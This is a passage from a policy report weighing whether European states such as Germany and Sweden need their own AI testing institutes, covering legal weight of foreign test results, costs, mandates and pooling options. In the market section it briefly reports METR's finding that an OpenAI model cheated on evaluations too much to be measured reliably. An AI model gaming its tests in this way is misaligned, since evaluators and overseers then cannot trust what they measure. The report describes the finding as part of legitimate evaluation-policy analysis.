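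This is a government's assessment of its own country's exposure, and it mostly concerns companies that use AI. A testing institute is in a worse position because a company can switch to another model, but an institute that was studying Mythos cannot answer its question by testing a different one. Having several partner countries would not have helped, because every user lost access at once.

An institute can reduce the damage from a withdrawn model by saving its full records after every run and testing models from several developers. It should also keep some capacity to test open-weight models, which no government can switch off once the institute has downloaded them. These measures would leave the institute with some usable results and other models to test, though they would not replace the withdrawn model.

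An institute that relies on a partner's findings also risks that the partner's government may change its priorities. Wählisch points to CAISI's new mission as an example and suggests that the German institute could help German authorities challenge foreign assessments. In its international AI strategy of July 2026, the Dutch government says it wants new partnerships with like-minded countries. Several partners would give the Netherlands more than one opinion on a model, as long as they do not all rely on the same test.

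### Foreign results as evidence under the AI Act

EU law lets supervisors use a test by an institute outside the EU as evidence, just as they may use one by their own country's institute. The test would have less legal weight than a decision by another EU supervisor, because it creates no presumption that a product breaks the rules. If the Dutch authority decides that a product does, authorities in other member states must presume so too unless their own investigation shows otherwise.

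A foreign result also cannot replace an assessment by a notified body. The EU can authorise a body in another country to do that work only if it has an agreement with that country. A provider that assesses its own high-risk system has more freedom to use foreign tests. It may include them in its technical documentation, but it must show that they apply to the product it sells in the EU.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets conditions for tests of the most capable general-purpose models. NAAIMES notes that these evaluations must show internal validity (the result does not come from a fault in the test), external validity (it holds in real use) and reproducibility (someone else can obtain it again). South Korea and Singapore could meet the reproducibility condition fairly well for agent B's safety, but not for its ability to complete tasks.

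A supervisor or the AI Office would need at least the following from a foreign institute:

- the exact version tested, the date, and whether the safeguards were on
- the prompts in their original language, the settings, the tools and the limits on computing
- every run, including failed and discarded ones, with the full record of what the model did
- the marking rules, the law or standard behind them, and how often the automated marker agreed with people
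- who paid for the test, who provided access, and any limits on how others may use the results

Suppose Singapore's institute finds that a CV-ranking tool that German employers also use gives older applicants lower scores. The Bundesnetzagentur would first ask the provider whether its German customers have the version that Singapore tested. It would then repeat the test with German applications and vacancies, since the fault might appear only in English. It would also have to apply EU requirements, because Singapore's institute may have defined unfair treatment differently. If the German test shows the same gap, the agency can base its order on its own measurements and use the foreign result as support.

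## Arguments for and against a national testing task

Foreign institutes publish many of their methods and results, and the AI Office can now compel access to general-purpose models. A member state that already has to pay for product supervision may wonder why it should pay for public testing as well. The case for doing so has five premises:

1. Governments need independent knowledge of how AI behaves.
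2. Developers and the market do not supply enough of it.
3. Product supervision does not produce it.
4. EU and foreign bodies do not cover every national need.
5. A national body can supply what is missing at a reasonable cost.

Most of the disagreement is about how much the EU can do for its members and whether the benefits justify the cost.

### Whether governments need to find out for themselves

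Wählisch recalls that Germans debated this year whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system. Their government had little evidence of its own to contribute. CERTAIN, a German research centre for trusted AI, notes in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* that AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved in the model's release. Governments faced a similar problem in June, when the United States cut off foreign access to Mythos. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) reports that the official reason turned out to be overstated. A European government whose own staff had tested the model would have been better able to judge that reason at the time.

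Sceptics can reply that knowledge is worth paying for only if it changes a decision. A member state cannot keep a general-purpose model off the market, and it can read AISI's reports for free. But governments do decide which AI to buy, whether to warn hospitals about a product and how quickly public bodies must fix their software. Before each test, an institute could write down which decision the result might change, and drop the test if there is none, even if the test would help it keep up with the technology.

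### Whether the market supplies enough

Anyone can use a published test result without paying for it, so a private tester has trouble recovering the cost. Developers pay for tests, but they choose what to test and what to publish. No company has much reason to find out whether ten competing chatbots explain Swedish tenancy law correctly.

Still, private organisations do a great deal of testing, and some of their findings are unwelcome to developers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey mention METR's report in June that an OpenAI model cheated too much for METR to measure its abilities reliably. A government could pay METR, a university or a consumer organisation to run the tests it wants. That would be quicker than founding an institute and is probably the better choice for a single study.

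A government that buys tests regularly needs a few people who can specify them and recognise a bad one. It also needs someone without commercial ties to the developers, which rules out some of the best-qualified contractors. These are reasons for a small permanent staff, but they don't show that the staff must run every test themselves.

Some developers want governments to set up AI safety institutes. OpenAI is lobbying for one in Germany, according to Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register. OpenAI may value outside testing, or it may want an adviser without powers instead of a stricter regulator. Either way, a government should not let companies design the institute that will test them.

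### Whether supervisors could do it

Supervisors investigate particular products and rarely learn how common a fault is. One objection to a separate testing task is that a government could instead give the supervisor a few more staff and a research budget, since both jobs require the same skills.

The German figures show little spare capacity. The AI supervision bill that the government sent to the Bundestag estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 33.2 posts for its new tasks, costing about €6.2 million a year, or €188,000 per post, including materials and overheads. If complaints increase once the high-risk requirements apply, managers will be tempted to move researchers to casework, because the law requires the agency to supervise but only permits it to do research. A protected budget would reduce that risk. The premise therefore shows that testing needs its own money and staff,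 but does not rule out a unit inside the supervisor.

### What is properly national

National security is the strongest legal basis for a national testing task, because the EU treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act does not affect that responsibility and does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Fox and Leicht (2025) point out in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that the AI Office has no mandate in this area. Pralle and colleagues add that the Act defines systemic risk by its impact on the Union market and its spread through the value chain, not by how exposed any one state is.

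For example, a model might be able to attack a signalling system that only one country's railway uses. This would seriously endanger that country, but the AI Office might not consider it a risk at Union level. The railway could not easily send secret details of its network to Brussels, but a national institute with vetted staff could build a copy of the system and test several models on it.

The national security argument supports a national capacity for some secret tests, which is less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Most attackers exploit software that every European country uses, so one good test of a web browser serves all 27 EU states. The Court of Justice also ruled in 2020, in a case brought by the French group La Quadrature du Net, that a national measure is not exempt from EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security. A country's cybersecurity agency may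 already have people who can do the secret tests, so the capacity could be part of that agency.

Language is a weaker argument for national testing than it first appears. Each language needs its own test, because the gap between English and other languages varied widely in the international network's joint exercise. Each language community therefore needs to take part, but it does not need its own institute, because one institute can run the models while native speakers elsewhere write the prompts and judge the answers. Countries that share a language can also share tests, as the Netherlands could with Belgium for Dutch and Sweden with Finland for Swedish.

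Testing AI for public services is more clearly a national task, because benefits, taxes and court procedures differ from country to country. An authority that wants a chatbot for housing benefit should do its own testing, since it knows its own cases best. But Sweden has 290 municipalities, and many will choose between the same few products. If one national team compares the products and publishes the results, the municipalities only have to check how the product they choose works with their own data.

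The last national task is advising the government. Bitkom reports that other British ministries now regularly ask AISI for advice, and wants the German institute to advise ministries in the same way. Pralle and colleagues expect this work to involve classified material and urgent questions, so they favour Berlin over the other cities that applied to host the institute. A European institute would find it hard to answer a minister's question overnight, particularly if the answer might embarrass another member state.

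Being close to ministers is also a risk, because a minister may want a test to support a decision already made. The institute can reduce this risk by publishing its methods and as many results as security allows, and by recording which tests ministers asked for.

In *Getting frontier access*, Grimm suggests that the institutes could also act as a link between European governments and American frontier companies, to help governments get access to the best models. That would be useful, especially if a company has to choose whom to serve first. However, an institute would then be asking a company for a favour while judging its product. The ministry that wants to use the model should negotiate for it and leave the testing to the institute.

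### What it costs

AISI's budget is £66 million a year, a little over €76 million. According to Bitkom, the institute has more than 250 employees, so the budget comes to about €300,000 per employee, including equipment and all other expenses. Fox and Leicht suggested that Germany spend about €60 million a year. Bitkom wants at least €100 million in total for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that. Bitkom's €75 million is about twelve times the estimated cost of the Bundesnetzagentur's new supervisory work.

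Bitkom proposes releasing the money in stages, as the institute hires first-rate people. It also wants the institute to first appoint a technical director with an international reputation, because good researchers care about their colleagues as well as their salary. AISI's founders recruited their first team in eleven weeks, with personal help from the prime minister. A government that cannot offer similar support should be cautious about copying AISI's budget.

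Public pay scales make recruitment harder, but even a small testing institute could afford to pay more. Direct staff costs in the Bundesnetzagentur estimate average about €111,000 per post. Spending €250,000 each on ten senior testers instead would add about €1.4 million a year, which is about 2% of a €75 million budget and almost a fifth of a €7.5 million one. The main obstacle in Germany is the legal limit on pay at federally funded bodies, which parliament would first have to relax.

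It is hard to say whether the benefits justify these sums. A government can estimate the benefits of product tests. If it spends €500 million a year on AI for public services, a €7.5 million institute pays for itself by improving the value of those purchases by 1.5%. A state that spends €50 million would need a 15% improvement, which is unlikely. Governments can't make the same calculation for security tests, because their value depends on preventing rare and possibly very expensive attacks. Someone who thinks such attacks are likely will find €75 million cheap, and testing institutes have no published record of prevented attacks that could settle the question.

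### What a small state could do with a tenth

A tenth of the British budget is about €7.5 million a year. For Sweden, with 10.6 million people, this would be about 70 cents per person, somewhat less than the British pay for AISI. For Estonia it would be about €5.50. One way to spend it, with invented figures, is:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 25 staff, including offices and overheads | €5.0 million |
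| Computing and fees for commercial models | €1.0 million |
| Native speakers, lawyers and other outside markers | €0.7 million |
| Secure rooms and security monitoring | €0.5 million |
| Joint tests with other countries | €0.3 million |

About 15 of the 25 would be testers. Four small teams could perhaps complete eight comparative tests a year, including repeats of earlier ones. If two people spent three minutes each on each of the 20,000 answers in the consumer-law test of ten chatbots, the marking would take 2,000 hours and cost €100,000 at €50 an hour. Marking eight such tests this way would exceed the budget for outside markers, so the institute would need automated marking for most of them, with people checking a sample.

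A small institute could also take part in security tests, because running a model is often the cheap part of a test. At the median costs reported for AISI's Zero Energy range, all completed runs by OpenAI's two newest models would have cost less than $7,000. But AISI spent five months building the range and needed specialists to check what the models did. A small institute could run a partner's range or build one unusual part of it, such as a copy of a national identity system, but it could not cover hacking, biology and loss of control over AI all at once.

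Above all, a small institute should not promise its government early access to every important model. A developer that already works with AISI has little reason to spend weeks with 25 testers elsewhere, unless those testers can find something AISI cannot.

### A narrow or a broad mandate

Bitkom, like Fox and Leicht, wants the German institute to concentrate on national security. Bitkom argues that a clear mission protects the institute's technical reputation and makes it harder for politicians to use it for their own ends. It would leave even AI competitiveness and data centres to other parts of government, although they could ask the institute for advice. Fox and Leicht would limit the institute to spotting new trends, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on threats. The German association of AI companies wants an institute for a still more specific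 purpose, to prepare Germany for AI-driven cyberattacks, according to Lobbyregister's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026).

There is a good practical case for giving the institute a narrow mandate. Twenty experts in cyberattacks can build up tests and contacts over several years, which twenty people who each cover a different subject cannot do. It is also easier to tell whether the institute is succeeding.

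Bitkom's other argument is that existing bodies already deal with labour law, consumer protection and data protection. This is less convincing, because those bodies enforce the law but few of them compare AI products systematically. Bitkom's members also sell many products that a broader institute might compare in public, though the frontier developers among them would face tests under either mandate.

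The concept that CERTAIN describes comes from researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the security research centre CISPA, and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg. They want a structure that connects standards work, frontier laboratories, German industry, science, politics and the authorities. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers, warns against simply building another centre and adding to the fragmentation. Their concept would bring in more expertise than a closed security institute could, and would help get test methods to the people who need them. The researchers also have an interest in this, since a broad institute would probably fund more work at centres like theirs. Maintaining links with all these groups may also take more of the institute's time than testing does.

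Even a narrow mandate would be better defined by the harm, such as attacks on essential services or help with biological weapons, with the institute deciding which models to test. Pralle and colleagues note that models specialised in genetic sequences could help someone design a dangerous pathogen although they are not general-purpose models, so an institute restricted to general-purpose models would miss them. If the mandate instead covered every powerful model, the institute would soon lose its focus.

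The German government is broadening its institute and also wants it to assess the opportunities AI offers. That could blur the institute's role if ministers start to expect good news from it. A fixed division of the budget would be safer. With €75 million a year, Germany could reserve 20%, or €15 million, for comparing products that consumers and public bodies use. That is twice the budget of the small institute described above and would leave €60 million for security.

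### Sweden, a state with supervisors but no testing institute

Sweden fits the contrast fairly well. On 4 June 2026 the government named five authorities under the AI Act (Regeringen, *Uppdrag att vara nationella behöriga myndigheter enligt AI-förordningen*, 2026). The post and telecoms regulator supervises AI in employment, so it would handle a complaint about a CV ranker. It is also the single point of contact and must set up the Swedish sandbox. The data protection authority, the financial regulator and the medical products agency supervise other fields, and the accreditation agency approves most notified bodies. The assignment ends on 31 December 2026, so the government must extend or replace it.

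Sweden appears to have no testing institute. *Sweden's AI Strategy* (Government Offices of Sweden, 2026) aims to put the country among the world's top ten in AI, with simpler rules and more AI in public services. The government budgeted SEK 479 million for AI and data in 2026 and about SEK 500 million a year from 2027 to 2030, according to *A workshop, a factory and a bigger sandbox* (2025), a commentary by the Swedish technology industry association TechSverige. A €7.5 million institute would take roughly a sixth of one year's funding.

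Part of the money goes to an "AI workshop" that the tax and social insurance agencies are setting up for public administration. Skatteverket's *Målet för AI-verkstaden* promises public bodies a secure test environment and legal guidance in 2026. The state research institute RISE offers closed systems where authorities and companies can try open models on sensitive data, offline if necessary, according to Evertiq's *RISE erbjuder AI-sandlådor för test av känslig data* (2026). These services let a municipality, for example, check whether a tool works for its own purposes, but they do not give the public a comparison of competing products.

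Sweden has also assigned some of the security work to existing agencies. In July the government told the national cybersecurity centre, part of the signals intelligence agency FRA, to coordinate work against AI-driven cyber threats. The decision, Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Försvarets radioanstalt att samordna och stärka samhällets arbete med cybersäkerhet* (2026), also makes the centre the national contact for companies that build advanced models. The centre had to report orally by 13 November, and its proposals for further work must fit within FRA's expected budget. Nordic Defence Sector's *FRA and the Swedish Armed Forces to develop AI against cyber threats* describes another assignment without extra money, with a final report due in January 2027.

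This is a reasonable start. A foreign institute that discovers a threat to Sweden now knows whom to contact, and the centre should be able to understand a finding about software. It is less clear who would assess a warning about biological weapons, or test whether chatbots give more dangerous advice in Swedish than in English. An intelligence agency is also unlikely to publish consumer tests. Sweden saves the cost of an institute, but relies on others for much of the information an institute could give the public.

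### Four options compared

A state that wants to fill such gaps can choose from at least four arrangements. The costs for the supervisor's unit and the European institute are rough estimates. The unit's cost is based on ten people at the Bundesnetzagentur's average cost per post. The institute's is based on a budget of €75 million a year, split among all 27 member states by population.

| | Full national institute | Small specialised institute | Unit inside the supervisor | Pooled European institute |
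|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the state | €60–75 million | About €7.5 million | About €2 million | About €14 million for Germany, €1.8 million for Sweden |
| Tests of frontier models | Several dangerous abilities | One speciality | Mostly public versions | Several dangerous abilities |
| Access to unreleased models | Possible once it has a reputation | Mainly through partners | Difficult, because developers fear enforcement | Possible, if it is independent of the AI Office |
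| Secret national tests | Yes | A few, with vetted staff | Only with a security agency | Difficult |
| National language and services | Good, if the mandate includes them | Good, if it specialises in them | Good for regulated products | Depends on staff from each country |
| Advice to the national government | Fast and broad | Fast but limited | Fast on products | Slow, with 27 governments to serve |
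| Main danger | High cost and too few experts | Too small to keep its staff | Casework displaces research | Large states set the priorities |

The best-known European proposals for pooling resources are about building AI models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want Sweden and other mid-sized economies to develop frontier models together, because none of them has enough computing power, energy and talent alone. *Building CERN for AI*, a plan for a joint European laboratory by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. A mid-sized state that cannot afford to build such models can still afford to test them, because a large testing institute costs less than a hundredth of that sum per year.

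The better argument for pooling tests is the shortage of experts. If each of the 27 member states set up an institute with 25 staff, they would need 675 people, more than two and a half times AISI's staff. They would also spend about €200 million a year in total, mostly on institutes too small to test the most dangerous abilities. A single European institute could use the same experts more efficiently. The European Commission is also considering joint purchases with member states when they need timely access to frontier general-purpose AI.

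Some duplicate testing is worth funding. South Korea and Singapore tested the same agents and got different results for which one completed the most tasks. Neither country would have found this discrepancy by testing alone. If Europe had only one institute, an error in its test could mislead all 27 governments. Having two or three institutes repeat the most important tests would reduce that risk, but building 27 separate cyber ranges would mostly waste money.

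Pooling could also start with only some of the 27 states. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey suggest starting a model-building partnership with a few countries that share costs, access and decisions, and adding others later. The same approach would suit testing. The Netherlands, for example, could join with countries that have similar security rules, without waiting for the whole EU to agree on who may see what.

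Sweden could also combine the options by paying its €1.8 million share of a European institute and employing ten testers of its own for about €3 million, at AISI's cost per employee. The total would be just under €5 million a year. The testers could compare products for Swedish public services, supply Swedish prompts for the joint tests and explain the European results to ministers. The cybersecurity centre would remain responsible for secret tests of Swedish infrastructure, and would need extra money if the government wanted it to do more than coordinate.
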